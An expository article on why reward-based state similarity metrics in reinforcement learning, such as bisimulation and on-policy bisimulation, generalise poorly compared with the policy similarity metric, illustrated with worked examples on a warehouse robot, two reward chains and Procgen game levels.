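# Why reward-based state similarity generalises poorly in reinforcement learning

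## How reinforcement learning measures the similarity of two states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the task's designer assigns to events, such as plus one for a delivery or minus one for a collision. Any task of realistic size has far more situations than an agent can learn about one at a time, so the agent must apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. How well this works depends heavily on how similarity is defined. Under a common definition based on reward, two situations are similar if the same actions bring similar rewards in both and lead to situations that are also similar.

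A theorem supports reward-based similarity, and researchers still build on this measure in 2026. But it generalises poorly. Agents that rely on it can do badly in environments they weren't trained in, because two states may call for the same actions but earn different rewards, or call for different actions but earn the same rewards.

### A robot with four states

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action.

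For example, a warehouse robot might have one parcel to deliver. Its four states are Dry (an aisle with a dry floor), Wet (an aisle with a wet floor), Dock and Done, and its two actions are drive and wait. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the robot where it is. Driving from Dry always brings it to Dock. Driving from Wet brings it to Dock with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels spin and it stays in Wet. Driving at Dock delivers the parcel, gives a reward of 1 and moves the robot to Done, where it stays and receives no further reward.

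A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in Wet, slips once, reaches the Dock on its second try and delivers on its third step has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, which is the average over all chance outcomes. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return, which for this robot means driving in Dry, Wet and Dock. The optimal values, written V*, are 1 at the Dock, 0.9 in Dry and 0 in Done. In Wet, the value v solves v = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v), which gives about 0.878.

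Suppose the warehouse has a thousand dry aisles that differ only in the colour of their shelves. An agent that stores a separate value for each aisle must learn the same thing a thousand times. State abstraction avoids this by treating several states as one, or by giving them nearby representations, so that what the agent learns in one applies to the others. A representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an observation before it chooses an action or predicts a value. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe abstraction as ignoring irrelevant state information, and they consider identifying what is irrelevant essential to any transfer of knowledge between tasks.

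States can be merged to different degrees. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, use a five-state example to show the two extremes. If the distance isolates every state, nothing learned about old states carries over to a new one. Setting the distance between all states to zero lets the agent generalise easily, but it gets the values wrong. A distance between these extremes has to reflect how the states behave.

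The need is greatest in zero-shot transfer, where a policy is used without further training in an environment outside the training set. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this strictly, ruling out any data from the test environments as well as any extra training there. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues think the setting matters because current agents often learn too slowly, or too unsafely, to be deployed without a good deal of prior training. One of their examples is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and then tests it on the full distribution of levels.

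In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) describe the same setting as a family of MDPs that share their actions but have no states in common. The agent trains on a few of these MDPs and must then act in the rest. For the robot, this would be a new building where every aisle is a state it has never been in, and it can rely only on the resemblance to the old aisles.

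### The bisimulation metric

The strictest notion of similarity is bisimulation, which reinforcement learning took from the theory of concurrent processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. Merging such states is safe but rarely possible. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact abstraction doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. Even if the robot's wheels slipped in Wet only once in a thousand tries, Wet and Dry would not be bisimilar. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) notes that sorting states into bisimilar groups also doesn't measure how different two groups are.

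Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In the form now usual, the bisimulation metric d satisfies

d(x, y) = max over actions a of { |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) }

where P(x, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state x, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions. For each action the formula adds the gap in immediate reward to a discounted gap in what comes next, and it keeps the action with the largest total. Where the contrast with later versions matters, "all-action" is a convenient name for it.

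Ferns and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance as a shipping problem. One distribution is a supply of probability, spread over the states, and the other is a demand. Shipping an amount p of probability from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to a plan's total. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total among all plans that turn the supply into the demand. For the robot, driving from Dry puts all the probability on Dock, and driving from Wet puts 0.8 on Dock and 0.2 on Wet. The best plan leaves 0.8 in place, which adds nothing, and ships 0.2 from Dock to Wet, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.2 × d(Dock, Wet).

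The unknown d appears on both sides of the definition, because comparing where two states lead requires the distances between their possible next states. It can be computed by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

Only rewards count in the first round, because all distances between states start at zero. The distance between Dry and Wet is 0, since both actions give a reward of 0 in both states. The distance between Dock and Wet is 1, because driving gives a reward of 1 in Dock and 0 in Wet. The second round uses these distances to compare the states the robot moves to next. For Dry and Wet, the reward gap under "drive" is 0 and the future gap is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. Both gaps are 0 under "wait", so the new distance is the maximum over the two actions, 0.18.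 For Dock and Wet, the reward gap under "drive" is 1. The robot moves from Dock to Done, but from Wet it usually moves to Dock, so the future gap is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72 and the total is 1.72.

| Pair of states | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final distance | Difference in V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and Wet | 0 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Dock and Wet | 1 | 1.72 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Wet and Done | 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
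| Dock and Done | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike exact bisimulation, the distance responds smoothly to small changes. When the chance of a slip in Wet is reduced from 0.2 to 0.001, the distance between Dry and Wet falls from 0.34 to about 0.002.

### The guarantee

In every row of the table the difference in optimal value is no larger than the distance. This holds in general:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) for all states s and t.

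Ferns and colleagues proved the inequality by induction, in a version with adjustable weights on the two terms. Their proof relies on the fact that optimal values and bisimulation distances can be calculated in similar ways, through repeated updates that start from zero. To calculate V*, each round sets every state's value to the highest total, over its actions, of reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Before the first round, all values and distances are zero, so the inequality holds.

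Suppose the inequality holds after n rounds. The gap between two maxima is never larger than the largest gap between corresponding terms. So in the next round, the difference in value between s and t is at most the largest, over actions, of the reward gap plus γ times the gap between the average next values. The shipping plan limits that last gap, because moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the average by at most the difference in value between u and v, which by assumption is no larger than the distance between them. The averages therefore differ by no more than the smallest total distance, weighted by the probability moved, that any plan achieves. Substituting this bound gives the formula for the next round of distances, so the inequality holds after every round and in the limit.

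If distances between representations approximate bisimulation distances, the error of a value function built on those representations is bounded. This is the main attraction of measuring state similarity this way. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists it first among the benefits of methods that build representations from distances. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses it as the theoretical basis of a method for agents that learn from images.

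Zero-shot transfer involves states from different MDPs. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the inequality holds for these too, using a version of the metric that pairs each action with its closest counterpart instead of the action with the same name. They also bound the value lost by copying a policy. If an agent in a new task finds the nearest state of an old task and takes the counterpart of the optimal action there, its loss of value is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its match. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 20. The robot can never earn more than 1, so for a task like its own the bound is informative only if every match is closer than 0.05. A very small all-action distance is good evidence that copying is safe, but such distances are rare.

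### Following a single policy

One reason they are rare is the maximum over actions. Suppose the only change to the warehouse is that waiting in Dry now blocks traffic and reduces the reward by 0.5 per step. The optimal policy never waits there, so no optimal value changes. But the distance between Dry and Wet rises from 0.34 to 5, because under "wait" it now equals 0.5 plus 0.9 times itself. The two states are now further apart because of an action that no sensible policy takes, even though a good agent would treat them in the same way.

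Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the pessimism of the metric, and cites earlier work in which it made for poor policy transfer. His remedy is the on-policy bisimulation metric, which papers often write as π-bisimulation. It compares only what happens under one given policy π:

d_π(x, y) = |R_π(x) − R_π(y)| + γ · W(P_π(x), P_π(y))

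Here R_π(x) is the expected reward, and P_π(x) the distribution over next states, when the agent follows π in x. The formula no longer includes the maximum. Under the optimal policy, the distance between Dry and Wet stays at 0.34 whatever the penalty for waiting.

The other motive was to reduce computation. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the number of operations needed in practice to compute the all-action metric is roughly the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions. For a thousand states, a tiny problem by current standards, that is around 10¹⁵ operations for each action. Dropping the maximum over actions removes the factor for actions. Deterministic moves allow a much larger reduction for either metric, because all the probability sits on one next state and the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two next states. A sampled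 step from x, with reward r and next state x′, and a sampled step from y, with reward r′ and next state y′, are then enough to compute a new estimate of the distance, |r − r′| + γ · d_π(x′, y′). An agent that follows π collects such steps anyway, whereas the all-action metric needs pairs of steps in which the agent took the same action in both states.

Castro proved that estimates from samples converge to the true distances in deterministic MDPs. When transitions are random, Castro and colleagues warn, sampled estimates of the all-action metric are generally biased, and practical algorithms for the on-policy version were valid only for restricted kinds of transition. Later methods use approximations. Of the five that Luo and colleagues benchmark, three replace the Wasserstein distance with a related distance that has a simple formula when next states are normally distributed, and two work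 from samples.

Deep reinforcement learning uses the distance to train the network that represents states. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the typical method, which compares the distance between two states' representations with their on-policy bisimulation distance and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. The layers that choose actions take only the representation as input, and states with nearby vectors tend to get similar actions, so any fault in the bisimulation distance can pass into the policy.

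Castro also showed that the values of two states under π differ by at most their on-policy distance, d_π. The all-action metric gives no such bound for an arbitrary policy. For example, one poor policy in the original warehouse drives in Dry and at the Dock but waits forever in Wet. Its values are 0.9 in Dry and 0 in Wet, a gap of 0.9, but the all-action distance between these states is only 0.34. The on-policy distance for this policy is 0.9, equal to the gap.

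The on-policy metric, however, loses a guarantee that the all-action metric provides. The all-action metric compares "drive" with "drive" and "wait" with "wait", so if it puts two states at distance zero, every action is worth the same in both, and the best action in one is best in the other. The on-policy metric compares whatever π does in x with whatever π does in y, even if those are different actions. In an example from Castro with γ = 0.9, two states each have an optimal value of 10K, for some reward K, but the best action is a in one state and b in the other. The all-action metric puts them 10K apart. Under the optimal policy both states yield the same stream of rewards, so their on-policy distance is zero, and an agent that merges them will choose wrongly in one of the two. Castro counted the mismatch of labels against the all-action metric, because the two states are equivalent once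 one renames the actions. That is a fair view if the aim is to predict value, but a policy has to output a or b, so it still needs to tell the two states apart.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

The value guarantee therefore covers the wrong quantity, at least for an agent that has to act in a new environment, because choosing an action requires only a ranking of the actions available in the current state. If the agent leaves a state for good whichever action it picks, adding 5 to the reward of every action there raises the state's value by 5 but doesn't change the ranking. Two states can also have equal values and opposite rankings, as in Castro's example.

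Agarwal and colleagues write that on-policy metrics, which compare rewards, can be "too restrictive" when two states have the same policy but different rewards, and "too permissive" when they have the same rewards but different policies. Their example of the second problem is a game in which the agent must jump over an obstacle at just the right moment.

Their alternative is the policy similarity metric (PSM), which makes one change to the on-policy formula. With π set to the optimal policy π*, the difference in rewards gives way to a difference between optimal actions:

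PSM(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(P_π*(x), P_π*(y))

For a finite set of actions, DIST is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If each policy picks a single action, DIST is 0 when the actions agree and 1 when they differ. For continuous actions such as motor torques, DIST is the difference between the policies' average actions. The Wasserstein term stays, but the PSM itself now supplies the distances between states that this term uses. Two states are therefore close only if their optimal actions agree now and continue to agree later.

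Rewards still determine which policy is optimal, but their size no longer directly affects the distance between states. The robot's best action is to drive in Dry, Wet and Dock. The choice of action in Done makes no difference, so we can assume the policy drives there too. Every PSM distance in the warehouse is then zero, whereas the on-policy bisimulation distance between Dry and Dock is 1.9, even though driving is optimal in both. Computing the PSM requires knowing the optimal actions, or a good approximation to them, in the environments being compared.

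In the table, "rewards" means the sequence of rewards an agent receives from each state onwards under the optimal policy, and "actions" means the optimal actions along the way. Bold marks the two cells where similarity in rewards does not match similarity in actions.

| | Same optimal actions | Different optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same rewards** | Both comparisons put the states close together, and sharing one policy is right. | **Disagreement.** On-policy bisimulation puts the states close together; an agent that treats them alike acts wrongly in one of them ("too permissive"). |
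| **Different rewards** | **Disagreement.** On-policy bisimulation keeps the states apart; the agent has to learn again what it could have carried over ("too restrictive"). | Both comparisons keep the states apart, and separate treatment is right. |

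## Two short tasks with the same best actions and different rewards

Two chains of three states are enough to produce the "too restrictive" error. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, one chain runs from x0 through x1 to x2, and the other from y0 through y1 to y2. The agent has two actions, a0 and a1. In both chains, the right action is a0 in the first state and a1 in the second, and the episode ends at the third. A right action moves the agent to the next state and earns r_x in the first chain or r_y in the second. A wrong action earns nothing. If we assume it also ends the episode, we get the distances that Agarwal and colleagues give.

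The job might be to open a box, where a0 turns the key and a1 lifts the lid. One customer pays 1 per step and another pays 3. Anyone who can do the job for one customer can do it for the other, so x0 and y0 are true counterparts, and so are x1 and y1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in x0 and 1 in x1, compared with 5.7 in y0 and 3 in y1.

### The distance between every pair

The distances are easiest to compute backwards from the end of an episode. Once the episode is over, every action earns 0, so the distance between x2 and y2 is 0. The distance between x1 and y2 is r_x, because the right action in x1 earns r_x and every action in y2 earns 0. Likewise, the distance between x2 and y1 is r_y.

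Action a1 earns r_x in x1 and r_y in y1 and ends the episode in both cases, while a0 earns nothing in either state. The distance between x1 and y1 is therefore |r_y − r_x|, or 2, under both the all-action and the on-policy bisimulation metrics.

For x0 and y0, action a0 gives a reward gap of |r_y − r_x| and leads to x1 and y1, which are another |r_y − r_x| apart. Action a1 earns nothing and ends both episodes. Both metrics give

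d(x0, y0) = (1 + γ) · |r_y − r_x| = 1.9 × 2 = 3.8.

The two metrics differ on the mismatched pair x0 and y1. The all-action metric compares a0 with a0 and a1 with a1. Action a0 is right in x0, where it earns r_x and leads to x1, but wrong in y1, where it ends the episode. The gap is r_x + γ · r_x = 1.9. Action a1 is wrong in x0 and right in y1, which gives a gap of r_y = 3. The metric keeps the larger of the two:

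d(x0, y1) = max{(1 + γ) · r_x, r_y} = 3.

The on-policy metric compares the right action in x0 with the right action in y1, although one is a0 and the other a1. The reward gap is |r_y − r_x|, and the next states are x1 and y2, which are r_x apart:

d_π*(x0, y1) = |r_y − r_x| + γ · r_x = 2 + 0.9 = 2.9.

Both metrics therefore put x0 closer to y1, where turning the key would be a mistake, than to its true counterpart y0. The PSM distance between x0 and y0 is 0, because the optimal actions agree at both steps. The distance between x0 and y1 is at least 1, because the optimal actions differ at the first step, and its exact value depends on how one compares an action with an episode that is already over.

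| Pair | Same best action? | All-action | On-policy | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 and y0 | yes | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| x0 and y1 | no | 3 | 2.9 | at least 1 |
| x1 and y0 | no | 5.7 | 4.7 | at least 1 |
| x1 and y1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When nothing is random, each distance in the on-policy column is the discounted sum of the step-by-step differences between two streams of rewards. The agent receives 1, 1 from x0, 3, 3 from y0, and 3, 0 from y1. The rewards from x0 and y0 differ by 2 at both steps, while those from x0 and y1 differ by 2 and then 1. The start of the badly paid job (x0) is therefore closer to the well-paid job when it is nearly over (y1) than to the well-paid job at its start (y0).

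### How large the difference in pay must be

Suppose that r_y is larger than r_x. The on-policy distance is (r_y − r_x) + γ(r_y − r_x) for the true pair and (r_y − r_x) + γ · r_x for the mismatched one. The first terms and the discount factor cancel when we compare the two, so the mismatched pair is closer whenever r_x < r_y − r_x, or r_y > 2r_x.

For the all-action metric, both (1 + γ) · r_x and r_y must be smaller than (1 + γ)(r_y − r_x). The first condition again gives r_y > 2r_x. The second rearranges to

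r_y > (1 + 1/γ) · r_x,

which is stricter because 1/γ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9 the second chain must pay more than 2.11 times as much as the first; at γ = 0.5 it must pay more than three times as much. Agarwal and colleagues give this stricter threshold as enough to mislead both metrics, which it is, but the on-policy metric already goes wrong at a factor of 2.

When r_y is between the two thresholds, only the on-policy metric fails. For example, if r_y is 2.05, the true pair is 1.995 apart under both metrics, while the mismatched pair is 1.95 apart under the on-policy metric and 2.05 apart under the all-action metric. Taking the maximum over actions makes the all-action metric very pessimistic elsewhere, but it helps slightly here because it accounts for a1 being worthless in x0.

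Below both thresholds the ordering is right, but the distance between true counterparts still isn't zero; it is 0.95 when r_y = 1.5. A network that reproduces this distance represents x0 and y0 differently, so the agent may have to learn in the second chain what it already knows from the first. That wastes experience but doesn't by itself cause a wrong action. Above the thresholds, the wrong state is closer than the true counterpart.

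### Copying actions from one chain to the other

Agarwal and colleagues also consider copying the optimal action from the nearest state of an old task. States where the episode is over are best left out, since they have no useful action to copy. (Under either bisimulation metric, y2 is only 1.9 from x0, closer than y0 or y1.)

Suppose the agent has learned the chain with reward 3 and now enters the chain with reward 1. In x0 the closest old state is y1, so the agent takes a1, which ends the episode. It receives 0 instead of 1.9. The match for x1 is correct, but the agent never reaches x1.

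Copying works in the opposite direction. The closest state to y0 is x0, at a distance of 3.8 under both metrics, while x1 is at 5.7 under the all-action metric and 4.7 under the on-policy one. The closest state to y1 is x1, at 2 under both metrics, while x0 is at 3 and 2.9 respectively. The agent therefore takes the right action both times and earns the full 5.7. This holds however large r_y becomes, because the rewards from y0 (3, 3 here) are always closer to the stream 1, 1 than to 1, 0.

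The distance between x0 and y0 is the same in both directions, but the set of candidates for the nearest state depends on the direction of transfer. An experiment that transferred a policy only from the low-reward chain to the high-reward one would show no problem with either metric.

Nearest neighbours can shape a neural network's training even though the network doesn't look them up when it acts. The training procedure used by Agarwal and colleagues takes a state from one environment and finds its nearest neighbour among the states that an optimal agent visits in another. It then adjusts the network to give these two states similar representations and to separate the first state from the others. Training with either bisimulation metric would push the representation of x0 towards that of y1 and away from that of y0, while training with the PSM would do the opposite.

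This comparison favours the PSM because the PSM takes as input the actions that the agent wants to transfer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the copying scheme impractical. They use the PSM on training environments, where good policies are available, and rely on the network to extend the resulting representation to new environments.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for the scheme. The expected discounted sum of total variation distances between the copied policy and the optimal one is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the PSM distance between the starting state and its match. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 19. Since the sum can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the bound is informative only for PSM distances below about 0.53. At distance 0, as for x0 and y0, it guarantees that the copied policy is optimal. The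 paper notes that no such bound holds if an on-policy bisimulation metric replaces the PSM.

### How far apart equal behaviour can be

The two chains last only two steps, which limits the distance between counterparts. In longer tasks, this distance can approach the largest possible bisimulation distance. If all rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the largest possible distance is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), which separates a state followed by a reward of R_max at every step forever from one followed by R_min at every step forever.

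Agarwal and colleagues state in Proposition C.1 that, for any ε > 0, there are two environments in which every pair of states at PSM distance 0 has an on-policy bisimulation distance of (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) − ε.

Two tasks with one state each are enough to show this. In both, the agent chooses between a0 and a1 at every step and stays in the same state. Action a1 always earns R_min. Action a0 earns R_max in the first task and R_min + ε(1 − γ) in the second, where the small extra term keeps it strictly better than a1. Since a0 is the best action in both tasks, the PSM distance is 0. The on-policy distance is the difference between the two tasks' rewards for a0, divided by 1 − γ, which is the figure in the proposition.

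With rewards between 0 and 3 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible distance between two states is 30. If a0 earns 3 in one task and 0.01 in the other, the two states are 29.9 apart, even though an agent should behave identically in both. The same problem arises in practice when levels of a video game need the same moves but have different expected returns.

### Reward changes that leave the best actions alone

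The second chain is the same as the first, except that every reward is multiplied by 3. Multiplying all of a task's rewards by a positive number multiplies the value of every action by that number, so the ranking of actions stays the same. But rescaling the rewards of only one of two tasks changes the reward-based distances between their states.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to the rewards are safe in this sense. Besides positive linear transformations, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant, they found a large family now called potential-based shaping. Designers often add extra rewards as hints, to speed up learning, and some hints change what the best policy is. Ng and his co-authors showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state.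 Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels with the potential it loses on leaving, so only −Φ(s) for the starting state remains. This shift is the same for every first action, so the ranking of actions can't change. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* uses the same argument for an exploration bonus, with a potential built from bisimulation distances. Its proof shows that the bonus lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by the same multiple of the potential.

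Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task, any other transformation may make the altered task's optimal policy a poor one in the original. With such assumptions, many more changes are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes the full set of reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. In the box example, any positive reward for each right action preserves the optimal policy, even if the two rewards are unequal.

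Shaping can distort a reward-based metric even when the overall level of reward is the same. Suppose both chains give a reward of 1 per step, and the second adds shaping with a potential of 1 in y1 and 0 everywhere else. Turning the key in y0 now gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and lifting the lid in y1 gives 1 − 1 = 0. The wrong action gives 0 in y0 and −1 in y1. The best actions don't change, and the return from y0 is still 1.9, but the agent receives all of it at the first step.

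The rewards are now 1, 1 from x0 and 1, 0 from x1, and 1.9, 0 from y0 and 0, 0 from y1. Under the on-policy metric, x1 is 0.9 from y0 and 1 from y1, so its nearest neighbour is y0 when it should be y1. This time copying fails in both directions. An agent that moves from the shaped chain to the plain one turns the key correctly in x0 but tries to turn it again in x1, and earns 1 instead of 1.9. An agent that moves in the other direction matches y0 with x1, lifts the lid too early and earns 0.

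The all-action metric still gives the right matches here, but a larger potential makes it fail too. With a potential of 3 in y1, the all-action distance from x0 is 5.4 to y0 and 4.9 to y1, so x0 is wrongly matched with y1.

### Normalising the rewards

An obvious fix is to put all rewards on a common scale first. Several bisimulation methods normalise rewards, mostly to keep training stable. *Learning Fused State Representations for Control from Multi-View Observations* (2025), a paper on agents that see through several cameras, uses a moving average to give rewards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It does this partly because reward values fluctuate with task difficulty and changes in the environment.

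The scale of rewards can decide whether such a method works. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined SimSR, which measures the distance between representations by the angle between them. This distance is at most 1, but with the common setting γ = 0.99, bisimulation distances can reach 100 times the range of the rewards, so the network cannot reproduce them. To fix this, they rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied the reward term by 1 − γ. In tests on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running robots, SimSR failed on almost every dataset without the rescaling, but with it performed about as well as the algorithm it was meant to improve. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) also point out, in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, that the factor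 1 − γ keeps all distances between 0 and 1 when the rewards lie in that range.

This solves a numerical problem within one task, but it doesn't help between tasks if both are scaled the same way, because the two thresholds depend only on the ratio of r_y to r_x. Dividing all rewards by 3 turns 1 and 3 into 0.33 and 1, and x0 is still closest to y1. Multiplying the reward term by 1 − γ shrinks every distance by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order either.

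Normalising each chain separately works when the rewards differ only in scale. Dividing each chain's rewards by its own largest reward makes the reward 1 per step in both chains and reduces the distance between true counterparts to 0. The program must keep separate statistics for each training task, which is easy enough if it knows which task each reward came from.

Normalising the rewards does not undo shaping, because no common factor or constant can turn the stream 1.9, 0 into 1, 1. In the shaped example, dividing by the largest reward makes matters worse. The streams from x1 and y0 both become 1, 0, so their on-policy distance is 0, although the best action is to lift the lid in one state and turn the key in the other. The table shows the on-policy distances for each version of the second chain, with the first chain always giving a reward of 1 per step.

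| Second chain | x0 and y0 | x0 and y1 | x1 and y0 | x1 and y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 per step | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pays 3 per step | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Pays 1 per step, with shaping | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The same, divided by its largest reward | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |

The PSM distance is 0 between x0 and y0, and between x1 and y1, in every row.

### The value guarantee and the transfer bound

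The bisimulation metric guarantees that the optimal values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them. The optimal values of x0 and y0 are 1.9 and 5.7, a difference of 3.8, and the distance between the two states is also 3.8. The metric is therefore working correctly, and any other distance with the same guarantee must also put the states at least 3.8 apart. A network that predicts returns needs that separation, but one that only chooses actions would do better without it.

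The guarantee is loose for the mismatched pair x0 and y1, whose values differ by 1.1 while the distance between them is 3. A reader cannot tell from either number that the two states need different actions.

The other guarantee limits the loss from copying. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) applies the all-action formula to two states from different MDPs. This calculation gave the all-action distances between the chains above. Earlier work merged the two tasks into a single MDP and compared all its states with one another. Comparing only states of one task with states of the other takes less computation, and Tao, Xu and You prove that the resulting distances are still symmetric and obey a triangle inequality across three tasks.

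Their proof of the copying bound takes only a few steps. Suppose that the agent copies an optimal policy, that every new state is within d of its match, and that L is the largest loss of value in any new state. The optimal values of a new state and its match differ by at most d. The values of the copied policy in the two states differ by at most d plus γL, since any loss after the first step counts only at the discounted rate. So L is at most 2d + γL, which gives

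L ≤ 2d/(1 − γ).

If the copied policy wasn't optimal in the old task, its largest loss there, times (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), comes on top.

The bound is no use for transfer from the high-reward chain to the low-reward one. If the agent matches x0 with y0 and x1 with y1, the largest distance is 3.8 and the bound is 20 × 3.8 = 76, but the true loss is 0. If the agent matches both x0 and x1 with y1, their nearest neighbour, the largest distance is 3 and the bound is 60, but the true loss is 1.9, the entire return available in the chain. Since the loss can't exceed 1.9, neither bound rules anything out, and the worse match has the lower bound. Tao and his co-authors recommend choosing the nearest state because it minimises the bound, but in this example doing so selects the wrong action.

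The bound for the correct matching falls below 1.9 only if r_y is within 0.05 of r_x, a difference in reward of less than 5 per cent. But copying from the nearest state works until r_y reaches 2.11.

In a later paper, Tao and colleagues report that the loss stayed below twice the largest distance in all their tests, without the division by 1 − γ. They ran 100 trials at each of three discount factors, on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, but have not yet proved that this bound always holds. For the chains, the bound would be 6 for the nearest-neighbour match and 7.6 for the correct one. Both values are still too high to be informative, and the correct match still has the higher one.

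The later version of the metric, which pairs each action with its closest counterpart, does better. It also puts x0 closer to y1 than to y0, at 2.9 against 3.8. But the agent then looks for the action in x0 that most resembles lifting the lid in y1, which earns 3 and ends the episode. Turning the key in x0 earns 1 and leads to x1, so its distance from lifting the lid in y1 is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. Lifting the lid in x0 earns nothing, so its distance is 3. Turning the key is closer by 0.1, so the agent chooses the correct action.

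This translation requires knowing each action's reward in x0 and the state it leads to, and an agent that knew this could work out the best action without copying one. A policy network that gives similar representations the same action doesn't translate. Tao and colleagues note that keeping each action's name is typically good enough when two tasks share their actions. That fails here because the nearest state is at a different stage of the job.

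Their own application is a more natural use of the metric. They choose among hundreds of simulators of a wireless network to find those closest to the real network, so that a policy trained in simulation will work there. A simulator is supposed to reproduce the real rewards, so a difference in reward is a defect.

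## Game levels that call for the same moves but have different expected returns

Two levels of a video game that give the same reward can have different expected returns just because one is longer. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent avoids bombs on its way to a goal that is always to its right. The only reward is 10, for reaching the goal.

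Two of the levels open with the agent, the bombs and the platform in the same positions, and the correct move in both is to go right. The screens differ only in decoration, most obviously in the background, which is black in one level and blue in the other. But a trained agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the returns from the first screen are 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51.

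This gap is small because the discount factor is close to 1. Gaps grow when the agent fails some levels more often than others. The agent's average score on its training levels was 7.3, so it reached the goal only about 73 per cent of the time. If it always finished the black level but finished the blue level only half the time, the two values would be about 9.8 and 4.8.

### How the background gets into the policy

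The agent in this example uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the value of each state under that policy. PPO trains the actor by comparing the outcome of an action with the critic's prediction. In agents that learn from images, the actor and critic usually share one network up to its last layer, so both use the same representation.

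Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns. If the representation described only the agent, the bombs and the platform, the critic would have to predict the same value for both first screens. The error would be smallest at the average, 9.64, which is too low for the black level and too high for the blue one. The screen shows only part of the level, so the distance to the goal can't be worked out from the objects on it. In training, it can be predicted from the background, because there are only 200 levels to memorise. Background patterns also vary along a level, so they can indicate how many steps remain. The shared layers therefore come to encode the background, and the actor's last layer receives this information as part of its input.

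This does no harm on the training levels. In a new level, the background may be unfamiliar or may resemble that of a training level with a completely different layout. The representation then changes even though the agent is in a familiar situation, and the agent may choose a different action as a result.

This argument is about value prediction. PPO doesn't compute a bisimulation metric or any other distance between states. But the error is the same as in the two chains, because the training objective separates states by their returns even where the best action is the same. A bisimulation metric would separate the two first screens much further than the critic does. The two rewards of 10 arrive at different times, so the on-policy distance is 9.76 + 9.51 = 19.27. The blue-level state closest to the black level's first screen is the one with 24 steps to go, at distance 0, regardless of which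 move is right there.

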